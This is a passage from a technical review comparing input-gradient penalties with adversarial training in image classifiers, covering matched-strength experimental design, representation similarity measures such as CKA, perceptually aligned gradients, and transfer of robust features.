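The penalty weight can be set without trial runs by matching the first-order coefficient. To first order, the adversarial loss is the clean loss plus ε‖g‖∗, so the weight on the gradient norm divided by the weight on the clean loss should equal ε. For Swin-B, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used 1.5 times this ratio. The value of ε must be in the units of the network's input. Their network receives pixel values divided by a standard deviation of 0.225, so a change of 4/255 in a pixel is a change of 0.070 in the input, and using 4/255 directly would make the penalty 4.4 times too weak. A squared penalty, (λ/2)‖g‖², has no single matching weight, because its derivative with respect to the norm is λ‖g‖, which equals ε only on images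 whose gradient norm is ε/λ.

The two Swin-B networks are already matched on mean gradient norm and nearly matched on clean accuracy, so a test of whether features differ at equal mean gradient norm could start with them. But the mean includes misclassified images, on which the adversarially trained network has the larger gradients, so that network probably has the smaller gradients on images it classifies correctly. Matching the mean over correctly classified images would be better.

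Giving both methods equal compute would favour the penalty more than giving them equal epochs does, because at the measured times per batch, 100 epochs of three-step adversarial training take as long as 159 epochs with the penalty. Matching compute is useful to someone choosing a method, but it matters little for comparing the features the two methods produce.

Each method has one main strength setting. An experimenter can match the two methods on one quantity at many strengths, but matching them on a second usually fixes both settings, and the methods will then generally differ on a third. This is the main reason to train at several strengths and compare whole curves. If one method's curve of robust against clean accuracy lies above the other's everywhere, that method is better however the user weighs the two accuracies. The vertical axis can instead show a measure of features. The horizontal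 axis should then be clean or robust accuracy, since a penalty weight and a perturbation budget have no common scale.

### The Swin-B figures at equal clean accuracy

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues report results at two penalty strengths in enough detail to estimate the gap at equal clean accuracy. The third row gives this estimate.

| Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
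| Penalty, weight 1.2 | 77.78 | 51.58 |
| Penalty, weight 1.4 | 76.28 | 52.48 |
| Penalty, interpolated | 77.20 | 51.93 |
| Adversarial | 77.20 | 56.12 |

Between the two penalty weights, the penalised network loses 1.50 points of clean accuracy and gains 0.90 points of robust accuracy, or 0.6 points gained per point lost. At that rate, giving up the 0.58 points of clean accuracy needed to match adversarial training would raise its robust accuracy by 0.35 points, to 51.93. Adversarial training reaches 56.12, so the gap in robust accuracy would be about 4.2 points, compared with 4.54 before matching. The difference in clean accuracy therefore explains very little of the original gap.

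The straight line between the two penalised networks also applies to a system that answers each image with one of them. If the system picks the one with the stronger penalty 39% of the time, its expected clean accuracy is 77.20%. Its robust accuracy is at least 51.93% if the attacker can't predict the pick, because a single perturbation then has to work against both networks.

The estimate is still approximate. To save computation, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues produced the higher-weight network by training the finished lower-weight network for another 30 epochs. If the extra epochs alone would have raised robust accuracy, the line is too steep and the true gap is closer to 4.5 points. If 30 epochs were too few for the new weight, the gap could be smaller. The paper also reports different figures in places, 76.20% for clean accuracy and 56.16% for the robust accuracy of adversarial training,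 but these change the gap by less than 0.1 points. A bigger uncertainty is that each setting has only one run, so the effect of the random seed is unknown.

No penalty weight in the sweep reached 56.12% robust accuracy, so matching the two methods on that measure requires weakening adversarial training. An experimenter could adversarially train networks at 2/255 and 3/255, test all the networks at 4/255, and choose the adversarially trained one with robust accuracy near 52%. Its clean accuracy would presumably be higher than 77.20%, and the difference between its clean accuracy and the penalised network's would be the clean accuracy lost by using the penalty. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained adversarially only at 4/255, so their results do not include this comparison.

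Finlay and Oberman's older CIFAR-10 results include networks adversarially trained at two budgets, and the penalised network's robust accuracy is about 5 points below one and 13 below the other. Interpolating between the two to match the penalised network's clean accuracy of 90.98% gives a robust accuracy of 48.3%, which is 7.0 points above the penalised network's. This interpolation is rougher than the one for Swin-B because it spans ten points of clean accuracy, but it gives one estimate of the gap instead of two very different ones.

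### Arms and procedure

A fair test needs four arms: ordinary training, the penalty, adversarial training, and training on images with random noise. The noise arm measures how much of an effect comes from training on altered images of any kind. It is not a neutral control, because *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) notes that penalising the gradient norm is equivalent to training with normal noise in the limit of infinitely many noise samples. But noise of the same per-pixel size as the adversarial perturbation is a much weaker treatment. If a gradient has entries of equal size at all 150,528 pixel values, the worst-case perturbation of that size changes the loss about 388 times as much as typical random noise.

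The procedure is as follows.

1. Before training anything, write down the claim, the quantity to match, the measures of features, and the largest difference that will count as no difference.
2. Prepare several starting networks and give a copy of each to every arm. Use the same images in the same order, the same augmentation (random cropping, recolouring and so on), the same number of epochs and a smooth activation function.
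3. Give each method the same number of trial runs for choosing its learning rate, warm-up and weight decay, and judge the trials on held-out images.
4. Train each method at about five strengths.
5. Check every network for gradient masking and exclude those that fail.
6. Find the strengths at which the arms match, then retrain at those strengths from new starting networks.
7. Measure the representations of the retrained networks.

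The retraining in step 6 guards against chance results, since with five strengths per arm, some pair will look well matched or unusually similar in its features by luck.

Starting every arm from the same pretrained network removes one source of variation, but all the arms may keep some of that network's features, which would make them look more alike than if they had trained from scratch. At least one set of runs should therefore start from random weights. The ordinary arm also needs the extra epochs, because otherwise the effect of further training would look like an effect of the method.

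Tuning both methods equally well can require different settings. Srinivas and colleagues lowered the learning rate in proportion to the penalty's weight when the weight was large, and a penalty arm that could not do this would be at a disadvantage. In the Swin-B experiment, the penalised arm used half the learning rate of the adversarial arm, a warm-up rate ten times higher, and batches of 532 images instead of 512. The adversarial arm followed a published recipe unchanged. These choices are reasonable, but the arms were not trained on the same batches, and it is hard to tell which was tuned more.

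The check for gradient masking has to come before any measurement of features, because a network with misleading gradients may have been matched on a robust accuracy it doesn't have. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) ran this check on six adversarially trained language models and excluded the two on which a ten-step attack raised the loss by over 0.10 more than a one-step attack did. This check is too weak by itself for a network trained with a penalty, because both attacks follow gradients. That network also has to be tested with AutoAttack and with adversarial examples transferred from the adversarially trained network.

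This comparison takes a lot of compute at full scale. One Swin-B run of 100 epochs took Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues about a week on eight GPUs. Testing two methods at five strengths, with five starting networks for each combination, would require fifty runs and take roughly a year on the same hardware, before any retraining. A ResNet-50 with GELU, or an even smaller network on CIFAR-10, is a more realistic choice.

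### How comparisons go wrong

The most misleading error is to test a penalty with a network that didn't train properly, as happened with the ResNet-50 with rectifiers. Someone studying only that network would have concluded that the penalty gives little robustness and poor features, when both results came from poor optimisation. A simple check is to repeat the run with a lower learning rate or a longer warm-up. If the training objective ends up clearly lower, the first run was too poorly optimised to test the penalty.

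Comparing two methods at a single strength can suggest a false difference or hide a real one. Srinivas and colleagues trained networks with several methods at many strengths and found that the input gradients look more like images as strength increases, up to a peak, and then less so. If two methods follow the same curve but the experimenter sets one at the peak and the other beyond it, their gradients will look different. Two methods with different curves can also look the same if the experimenter tests them only at the strength where the curves cross.

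A difference in accuracy between two networks is easy to mistake for a difference in their features. On CIFAR-10, the penalised network of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues had a clean accuracy eight points higher than the adversarially trained one. If its features then worked better on a new task, the cause could be either the method or the higher accuracy.

Agreement between predictions has the same weakness. Two networks with independent errors are both right on 81% of images if each is right on 90%, but on only 36% if each is right on 60%. Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, found that adversarially trained networks agree less with one another as the training budget rises, and concluded that robust networks do not converge on the same predictions. They compared agreement with the maximum that the difference in accuracy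 allows. That maximum is 100% for any two equally accurate networks, so it does not correct for the loss of accuracy that usually comes with a larger budget. Some of the fall in agreement may therefore come from more errors, and a better reference would be the agreement between ordinary networks of the same, lower accuracy.

Restricting the comparison to images that both networks classify correctly removes this effect, at the cost of leaving only the easier images.

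### What similarity scores leave out

Researchers often compare representations with a single score. The most common one is linear centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let R be a table with one row per image and one column per hidden unit, with each column's mean subtracted, and let R′ be the same table for the other network. Then

CKA = ‖R′ᵀR‖² / (‖RᵀR‖ · ‖R′ᵀR′‖),

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm. The score is 1 if the two sets of activations differ only by a rotation and a change of scale, and it does not depend on the order of the units.

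Because of the squares, the score depends mostly on the directions in which activations vary most. Suppose a representation has one direction with variance 100 and 99 directions with variance 1. Deleting the 99 removes about half of the total variance, but the CKA between the original and what remains is 0.995. If a penalty and adversarial training differ mainly in the low-variance directions, the difference will hardly affect CKA.

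Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, measured this on the language model BERT. They deleted the weakest directions of the last layer one by one until the score showed a larger change than is usual between two networks trained from different random seeds. They also trained a linear classifier on what remained, to see how much useful information was lost. Its accuracy started at 80%, compared with 50% for guessing.

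| Measure | Directions deleted before the change stands out | Accuracy of the linear classifier by then |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| Projection-weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% |

Orthogonal Procrustes rotates one set of activations to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining distance. Projection-weighted CCA finds pairs of directions, one in each network, whose activations are correlated. It seems the most sensitive of the three, but it also varies strongly with the random seed. By this measure, the seventh layers of two BERT networks that differed only in seed were further apart than the seventh layer was from any other layer of its own network. Ding and colleagues found Procrustes the most consistent overall. They also found a set of cases in which no measure predicted behaviour on new kinds of data better than chance.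 The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) collects further tests, and the measures rank differently depending on the test.

*Internal Representations of Vision Models Through the Lens of Frames* (2022) applies CKA to how a representation changes in a small neighbourhood of each image, and reports that this version distinguishes adversarially trained networks from ordinary ones where standard CKA has difficulty. The comparison should include a local measure because adversarial training and gradient penalties both act on small neighbourhoods.

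Raw scores are also too high when there are few images. For two unrelated networks with d hidden units each, whose activations vary equally in all directions, linear CKA on n images is about d/(n + d). With 1,024 units, that is 0.51 for 1,000 images and 0.09 for 10,000. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that this inflation grows with the width of the layer. Reporting the best match among all pairs of layers inflates the score again, because two 24-layer networks have 576 pairs, each with a chance of a high score. Measures that count shared nearest neighbours are much less affected. With 1,000 images, two unrelated networks share on average about 1% of each image's ten nearest neighbours.

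Their correction is to shuffle the images in one of the two tables many times, compute the score for each shuffle, and set the zero point near the top of that range. If the reported score is a maximum over layers, the score for each shuffle must be too. Penalised and adversarially trained networks of the same design have layers of the same width, but the inflation also depends on how evenly the activations spread over the directions, which training may change. The correction is therefore worth making even here, but it only rules out that the networks are unrelated, which nobody expects of networks trained on the same images. The score between two networks from the same arm with different seeds is a more informative reference.

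None of this helps if two networks use different parts of the image. In the earlier example, one network uses a mark on the left of each image and the other uses a mark on the right. If both marks always indicate the same class, the networks compute the same activations for every image, so any similarity score between them is perfect.

Klabunde and colleagues address this with inverted images, a technique from earlier work. They take a target image and a starting image of another class, then change the starting image by gradient descent until one network gives it nearly the same representation as the target. The resulting image contains the target's features that this network uses and, ideally, little else from the target. They then give this image to the other network. In the example, inversion would change only the left mark, so the second network would still respond to the starting image's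 right mark, and the measured similarity would drop sharply. They compare each pair of networks twice, once with each network's inverted images.

The choice of images and dataset changed their results more than the choice of measure did. They compared adversarially trained networks of different designs using CKA, Procrustes, the overlap of ten nearest neighbours and a topological measure. By all four measures, similarity on ImageNet rose with the training budget. On CIFAR-10 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet, only the overlap of neighbours rose significantly with ordinary images, but with inverted images the rise was consistent across all three datasets. Networks with similar representations didn't always make the same decisions. By the measures that compare whole representations, two networks' representations were more similar on images where their predictions differed than on images where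 they agreed. Retraining the final classification layers made the predictions more alike, so some of the disagreement came from those layers.

An ordinary network's inverted image looks almost exactly like the starting image, because a tiny perturbation is enough to change the network's representation. A second network will then respond to the visible starting image, so the low similarity between the two networks reflects the first network's vulnerability as well as its choice of features. Inverted images are therefore most informative for comparing arms matched on robust accuracy.

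Model stitching tests function more directly. It feeds the output of one network's early layers into another network's later layers through a small trained connecting layer, then measures the combined network's accuracy, which is easier to interpret than a CKA value. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) argues that CKA values have no intuitive meaning and finds that CKA on inverted images can differ considerably from stitching results.

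### Setting an equivalence margin

A claim that a penalty produces the same features as adversarial training needs more evidence than the lack of a significant difference, because a small, noisy experiment can miss even a large difference. Statisticians use an equivalence test instead. The experimenter fixes a margin in advance and claims equivalence only if the data rule out a larger difference. The usual version, called two one-sided tests, amounts to checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin.

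Suppose that ordinary and adversarially trained networks differ by 8 points on some measure of features, and that the experimenter will accept the penalty as a substitute if penalised networks score within 2 points, a quarter of that difference, of adversarially trained ones. Five starting networks each yield one penalised and one adversarially trained network. The average difference within a pair is 0.8 points, with a standard deviation of 1.2. The 90% interval runs from −0.3 to 1.9, which is within the 2-point limit, so the experiment supports equivalence. With three starting networks and the same average and spread, the interval runs from −1.2 to 2.8 and the result is inconclusive. An ordinary significance test would find no significant difference in either case.

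For a similarity score, the margin is harder to choose. The distance between two seeds can be too loose. In the BERT experiment, using it as the margin for CKA would have meant treating a representation as equivalent even though a linear classifier's accuracy on it had dropped from 80% to nearly 63%. The experimenter can instead delete directions from a representation until a linear classifier loses, say, 2 points, and use the resulting change in the score as the margin. If that change is smaller than the usual distance between seeds, the score is too coarse for the comparison.

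## Input gradients that look like images

The input gradient has one entry for every pixel value, so it can be displayed as an image. An ordinary network's gradient looks like noise, while an adversarially trained network's gradient looks like a rough drawing of the object in the input image. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues reported this in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), and researchers now call such gradients perceptually aligned. The effect suggests that adversarial training changes which features a network uses, towards patterns that people also use. This is evidence against explicit penalties doing the same only if networks trained with those penalties don't show the effect.

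### Marking the object and drawing the class

Srinivas and colleagues point out that researchers use the same name for related but different phenomena. In the simplest one, the gradient at a single image is large on the object and small elsewhere. In another, a network that has only learned to classify can also generate images. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues demonstrated this in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (2019), with roughly this procedure:

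1. Fit a normal distribution to the training images of the target class and draw a blurry starting image from it.
2. Compute the gradient of the target class's score with respect to the pixels.
3. Move the image a short step along the gradient, keeping it within a set distance of the start.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times.

The result resembles the target class if the network was adversarially trained, but an ordinary network produces a grainy version of the starting image. When the procedure starts from a photograph of another class, it is a targeted attack with a very large budget, typically a Euclidean length of 40 for ImageNet images with pixel values between 0 and 1. Spread evenly over an image's 150,528 values, that is a change of about 26/255 to each, more than six times the usual limit of 4/255.

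Generating images by following the gradient is the harder test, because the gradient has to remain meaningful along the whole path. A network could therefore have meaningful gradients at real images and still fail to generate images.

Experiments also differ in whether they display the gradient of the loss or the gradient of one class's logit. The loss gradient is a weighted sum of the logit gradients, with weights that sum to zero, so anything all the logit gradients have in common cancels out.

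### Randomised smoothing and small budgets

Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, repeated the image generation with randomised smoothing, a defence that involves no search for adversarial examples. A smoothed classifier averages a network's predictions over many copies of the image with random noise added:

f̂(x) = average of f(x + u), where each entry of u is normal noise with standard deviation σ.

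The averaging gives a guarantee against perturbations of limited Euclidean length. Kaur and colleagues used a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet images with added noise (σ = 0.5) and estimated each gradient from 20 noisy copies of the image. Following the gradient produced images that resembled the target class, though many lacked overall coherence. One "solar dish", for example, was several overlapping dishes. With σ = 1 the procedure tended to produce a single object, and with σ = 0.25 it scattered parts of the object over the image.

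Kaur and colleagues judged the images by eye. Their main experiments also combined training with noise and averaging the gradient over noise. Averaging alone has some effect, since the visualisation method SmoothGrad uses it to get sharper pictures from ordinary networks. Still, the experiments show that a network can have image-like gradients without training on adversarial examples.

The effect also appears in networks with little robustness. Aggarwal, Sinha and colleagues (2020), in *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients*, adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10 at per-pixel budgets from 1/255 to 8/255. The network trained at 1/255 had 90.95% accuracy on clean images, about the same as an ordinary network's 90.88%. Under ten-step PGD, its accuracy was 34.33% at 4/255 and only 4.53% at 8/255. Its gradients still looked like the images. Attacking the adversarially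 trained networks with a budget of 32/255 turned cats into dogs, frogs into deer and trucks into cars, while the same attack on the ordinary network only added noise.

They also measured how well networks locate a bird in a photograph when the training labels give only its species. An ordinary ResNet-50 placed the box around the bird well enough in 60.37% of images. Adversarial training raised this to 77.93% at the smallest budget they tried, but only to 69.93% at a budget four times larger. This too suggests that mild adversarial training is enough to get the benefit, and the measure does not depend on anyone's impression of a picture.

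By the first-order expansion, a matching input-gradient penalty should give nearly the same network as adversarial training at a budget of 1/255. If a budget this small is enough to produce image-like gradients, the penalty should produce them too.

### On- and off-manifold robustness

Srinivas and colleagues tested this in 2023 and proposed an explanation. Real images fill only a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values, and their explanation assumes that these images lie on a curved surface, called a manifold. At each image, the directions that run along the surface form the tangent space. A small step in one of these directions gives another plausible image, while a step off the surface adds something like static.

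Let f be one output of the network and g its gradient with respect to the image. Any noise vector u splits into a part along the surface and a part at right angles to it, u_off, and g splits in the same way. Two fractions then describe the network:

ρ₁ = E[(f(x + u_off) − f(x))²] / E[(f(x + u) − f(x))²]

ρ₂ = ‖g_off‖² / ‖g‖²

If ρ₁ is small, little of the network's response to noise comes from the off-surface part of the noise. If ρ₂ is small, the gradient lies almost entirely along the surface, so it resembles a difference between real images. They prove that ρ₁ approaches ρ₂ as the size of normal noise goes to zero. For small noise, f(x + u) − f(x) is about g·u, and the average of (g·u)² is σ²‖g‖². With u_off in place of u, the average is σ²‖g_off‖². Dividing the second average by the first cancels σ² and leaves ρ₂.

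The theorem shows that off-manifold robustness and on-manifold gradients are the same property when the noise is small. For larger noise, this equality also requires the surface to be nearly flat over the distance the noise covers. The theorem does not explain why training would produce such robustness or gradients.

A further argument concerns the ideal classifier, which gives the exact probability of each class (with a little noise in the data distribution, so that these probabilities exist off the surface too). Write sⱼ for the gradient of log p(x | j), the direction in which the image becomes more typical of class j. The gradient of the ideal classifier's log-probability for class y is

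s_y − Σⱼ p(j | x) · sⱼ.

Every sⱼ lies along the surface, so the gradient does too. If the background carries no information about the class, its entries are the same in every sⱼ. The probabilities add up to 1, so these entries cancel and the gradient is zero on the background. Srinivas and colleagues call the informative part of the image the signal, and hypothesise that gradients look aligned exactly when they lie on the manifold of the signal.

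This prediction is weaker for datasets with many varied classes. If backgrounds differ between classes, they help identify the class, so even an ideal gradient may not single out the object.

Why would a penalty that treats all directions alike have this effect? The squared gradient norm is the sum of the two parts:

λ‖g‖² = λ‖g_on‖² + λ‖g_off‖².

The training images differ along the surface, so a network needs some slope there to tell the classes apart. The slope off the surface contributes nothing to clean accuracy, so a penalty should remove that slope first. Accuracy should begin to fall only when the penalty is strong enough to reduce the slope along the surface. This argument doesn't assume that training involves a search for adversarial examples.

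Srinivas and colleagues add that in a linear model with weight decay, the weights are a combination of the training images, so the gradient has no off-surface part. Such a gradient does not guarantee robustness. In the earlier example with one strong coordinate and a hundred weak ones, weight decay produced a gradient that was a perfect copy of an example, but the attack succeeded every time. Adversarial training produced a more robust classifier with a less image-like gradient, which used only the strong coordinate and had a cosine similarity of 0.71 with that example.

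### Alignment at different strengths

To test the explanation in deep networks, Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 in four ways: with an input-gradient penalty, with a penalty on the change in output under random noise, on noisy images (as in randomised smoothing), and with PGD adversarial training under a Euclidean budget. They tested a wide range of strengths, with ten random seeds.

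They estimated the tangent space at each image, meaning the directions along the surface, with an auto-encoder that compresses the image to 128 numbers. Changing those numbers moves the reconstruction in approximately these directions. They then perturbed images by the same distance along and off the surface and measured how much the network's output changed.

Networks trained with little or no regularisation responded more to off-surface perturbations. As regularisation strength increased, this response fell steadily, while the response along the surface stayed roughly constant. At high strengths, the response along the surface also fell, and accuracy dropped steeply with it. Penalties, noise and PGD all produced this pattern, which the argument about the two parts of the gradient predicts.

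The curves are weaker evidence about ρ₁ and ρ₂ than they appear. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and for every direction along the estimated surface there are 23 off it. If a network responds equally to both kinds of perturbation at the same length, then to first order only about 4% of its squared gradient lies along the surface. For half of the squared gradient to lie there, the response along the surface would have to be 4.8 times the response off it. A network can therefore become relatively robust off the manifold, meaning that one curve falls below the other, while most of its gradient still points off the surface.

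They scored the look of the gradients separately, by comparing them with the output of a diffusion model:

1. Compute the gradient of the logits with respect to the image, either for one class or summed over all classes.
2. Use the diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise, to estimate the direction in which the image becomes more probable. If D(x, σ) is the denoised image, this direction is (D(x, σ) − x)/σ².
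3. Treat both results as pictures and measure their similarity with LPIPS, which compares the activations that they produce in AlexNet, an older image classifier.

The diffusion model replaces the ideal classifier, whose gradients nobody can compute. Before the comparison, Srinivas and colleagues fixed the diffusion model's noise level at the value that gave the best-looking pictures. The pattern was the same whether they summed over classes or used a single class.

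Similarity rose with strength, peaked and then fell under the penalty, noise training and PGD. Srinivas and colleagues distinguish three regimes. Weakly robust networks are accurate but have noisy gradients, those near the peak are accurate and have aligned gradients, and excessively robust networks lose both accuracy and alignment. On ImageNet, similarity rose with strength in adversarially trained networks from an earlier project. Srinivas and colleagues also trained networks at larger budgets on a 64 by 64 pixel version of ImageNet, and there similarity eventually fell.

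The curves show that an input-gradient penalty can produce the effect, but not that it does so equally well, because Srinivas and colleagues describe the curves' shape without testing whether the peaks have the same height.

Srinivas and colleagues directly tested whether robust networks ignore irrelevant parts of an image. They placed the letter A above or below each MNIST digit and added noise to either the letter or the digit. An ordinary network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and an adversarially trained network was much less sensitive to noise on the letter. They did not include a penalised network in this experiment.

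"Which Models Have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients? An Explanation via Off-Manifold Robustness" states that it has no rigorous explanation of why robust training leads to off-manifold robustness, and that its diffusion model only approximates the ideal classifier.

### The gradients of two matched networks

The two Swin-B networks of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues allow a closer comparison, because they have almost the same clean accuracy and the same mean gradient norm. Their gradients look like the images and like each other. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also compared the gradients with the edges in each of 10,000 ImageNet images. They measured edge strength at every pixel by applying standard filters for horizontal and vertical change and adding the squared results. For each image, they then correlated the logarithm of edge strength with the logarithm of the gradient's size.

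| Training | Correlation of edges with saliency map | Correlation of edges with loss gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −0.451 | −0.443 |
| Input-gradient penalty | +0.563 | +0.568 |
| Adversarial | +0.563 | +0.569 |

The saliency map shows, at each pixel, the largest absolute value of the class's logit gradient across the three colour channels. The negative correlation in the first row means the ordinary network responds most strongly to changes in flat areas such as sky or walls. Both robust networks respond most strongly to changes at edges, and to the same degree. The correlation varies between images with a standard deviation of about 0.16, so an average over 10,000 images is precise to about 0.002. This precision applies only to these two networks, because there is only one run of each method.

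One remaining difference, already described, is that on misclassified images the adversarially trained network nearly always has large gradients, while the penalised network often has small ones.

The adversarially trained network also has more input-gradient entries that are almost exactly zero, and nearly all the extra ones are in the green channel. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues suggest a link with digital cameras, whose sensors treat green differently from red and blue, but they could not test this without the original sensor data. Doubling the penalty on the green channel slightly lowered both clean accuracy (from 77.74% to 77.38%) and robust accuracy (from 51.66% to 51.38%). The near-zero entries are around a billionth in size, so they can hardly affect the loss to first order. They may reflect some other difference between the networks, but they do not explain the gap in robustness.

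### Training for aligned gradients

If image-like gradients were only a by-product of robustness, training for them directly would not make a network robust. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tried this with no adversarial examples. For every image x and every class t, they chose a target picture g(x, t) and added to the loss

λ · Σₜ (1 − cosine similarity between ∇ₓfₜ(x) and g(x, t)),

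where fₜ is the logit of class t. The cosine depends only on the gradient's direction, so this term puts no direct pressure on its length. In the simplest version, the target points from the image to the average image of class t. The most successful version took the targets from a diffusion model, as the difference between its output with the class label and without it. The table gives their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with accuracy under AutoAttack in the last two columns.

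| Training | Clean | Euclidean budget 0.5 | Per-pixel budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.61 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Aligned with class averages | 81.41 | 47.25 | 11.24 |
| Aligned with diffusion model | 78.56 | 55.39 | 23.97 |
| Adversarial, Euclidean | 86.79 | 60.82 | 19.63 |
| Adversarial, per-pixel | 82.49 | 56.57 | 37.59 |

Aligned training clearly produces robustness. Ganz and colleagues call this robustness comparable to that from adversarial training, which is fair for Euclidean attacks, though clean accuracy is eight points lower. Under per-pixel attacks, its accuracy is 13.6 points below that of the network trained against them. A higher λ made the gradients look better and the networks more robust, and adding the alignment term to adversarial training raised robust accuracy by one to five points.

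On STL, which has only 5,000 training images, alignment did much better than adversarial training. Accuracy at 4/255 was 43.53% for alignment with the diffusion model, 33.71% for alignment with class averages, and 28.30% for per-pixel adversarial training. The diffusion model may add outside knowledge of what images look like, but class averages use only the training set and also beat adversarial training. The adversarially trained network had only 54.90% clean accuracy, so it was a weak baseline.

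The experiment does not fully separate alignment from smoothness. The vector from x to the class average r is the gradient of −½‖x − r‖². If a network's gradients matched these targets exactly, the network would choose the class with the nearest average and its decision boundaries would be flat. Training gradients to align with targets that change slowly from image to image pushes the network toward a smooth function, even though the cosine does not depend on the gradients' length.

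Ganz and colleagues also write that earlier work on penalising gradient norms neither promotes nor exhibits aligned gradients. Sweeps by Srinivas and colleagues from the same year contradict this as a general claim about such penalties.

Aligning gradients with an image's edges alone is enough to produce some robustness. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained Swin-B for 128 epochs with a term that aligns the logit gradient with those edges, again without controlling the gradient's length. The network reached 76.80% accuracy on clean images and 35.02% under AutoAttack at 4/255, about 60% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training. They regard this as significant evidence that perceptual similarity directly causes robustness.

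Another possible explanation is that the network becomes more robust because its logits move together, rather than because it relies on edges to tell classes apart. The target picture is the same for every class, so training pushes all the logits to rise together when the edges get stronger. Raising all logits equally does not affect the decision, and it cancels in the loss gradient. The correlations fit this explanation. In the edge-trained network, the saliency map correlates with the edges at +0.61 but the loss gradient at only +0.39, whereas the two figures are almost equal in both of the other robust networks.

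A network's saliency map can look like the image even when the network is not robust. In a failed variant, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with GELU to align its saliency map with the image's edges, which constrains the gradient's absolute values but not its signs. Training succeeded and the map looked like the image, but the gradient's sign flipped rapidly from pixel to pixel and the network was not robust. Anyone who uses saliency maps as a sign of robustness should therefore also look at the signed gradient.

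### Saliency maps of 1-Lipschitz networks

Networks with a hard limit on their Lipschitz constant provide a further case without adversarial examples. Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues (2022), in *On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*, trained such networks with a loss from optimal transport, the theory of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest total cost. For two classes labelled +1 and −1, training minimises

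average of f over class −1 − average of f over class +1 + λ · average of max(0, m − y·f(x)).

The first two terms push the class scores as far apart as the Lipschitz limit allows. The last term penalises images with a margin below m.

The paper proves that the best possible solution's gradient at an image points along the line to the image's counterpart in the other class, where the two classes are paired to give the smallest total distance. It also proves that if the classes are separated and m is small enough, the point x − f(x)∇f(x) lies exactly on the decision boundary and is the nearest adversarial example. An attack on such a network is thus a step toward a real image of the other class, which would explain why its gradients are meaningful. A trained network only approximates this solution.

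On ImageNet, Serrurier and colleagues compared their constrained ResNet-50 with an ordinary one. To check whether the saliency maps mark pixels that matter, they replaced groups of pixels with random values and correlated the drop in the class score with the importance the map gave those pixels. The correlation was 0.240 for the constrained network and 0.004 for the ordinary one. On a task with only cats and dogs, the constrained network had almost no advantage (0.091 against 0.080). They also compared the maps with regions people marked as important for recognising objects. The constrained network's maps matched people's choices more closely than those of over a hundred other networks, including one trained specifically to match them.

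The constrained networks were less accurate than the ordinary ones, at 67% compared with 75%, though they reached 70% with twice as many parameters. Following the gradient changed digits and faces convincingly, but the results on ImageNet were less clear. The constrained networks also used a different loss and activation function and had no batch normalisation, so the main comparison cannot show how much of the effect comes from the Lipschitz limit.

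### How far the effect counts against penalties

Adversarial training produces input gradients that look like images, but so do an input-gradient penalty, training with noise, and a Lipschitz constraint combined with a suitable loss. Image-like gradients are therefore not evidence that penalties fall short. The evidence is strongest for the input-gradient penalty, which has matched adversarial training on edge correlation at ImageNet scale. Srinivas and colleagues did not include weight decay or layer-norm penalties in their sweeps, so their results do not extend to those methods.

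Equal edge correlations are also weak evidence that two networks have the same features. In the earlier example of the left and right marks, the two networks' gradients correlate equally with the edges but highlight different marks. A stronger test would compare the two networks' gradients directly on the same images, using the similarity between two adversarially trained networks with different seeds as the reference. Generating images would also test the networks away from the training images, where the penalised Swin-B is steeper and more curved than the adversarially trained one. Neither Srinivas and colleagues nor Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues generated images from their penalised networks.

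## Robust features and transfer to new tasks

Experiments on adversarially trained networks have measured how much their features reveal about the class and whether those features help with other tasks, while input gradients show only which pixels a network responds to. The features can make a new network somewhat robust without any further adversarial training, and they often transfer to new tasks better than features from ordinary training do. However, the best-known of these experiments did not test explicit penalties, and the main study of penalties and transfer did not match the strength of the penalties to that of adversarial training.

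### Useful features and robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

E[y · f(x)] > 0,

so that it tends to have the same sign as the label. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive when an attacker picks the worst perturbation for every image:

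E[min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of y · f(x + δ)] > 0.

The earlier example with one strong coordinate and a hundred weak ones contains both kinds. The strong coordinate equals y, so its average is 1 on clean inputs and 0.8 when the attacker can change each coordinate by 0.2. A weak coordinate, scaled up tenfold to have variance 1, also has a clean average of 1, but the attack lowers it to −1. Both are equally useful by this definition, but only the strong one is robust. If the attacker could change each coordinate by only 0.05, the weak ones would count as robust too.

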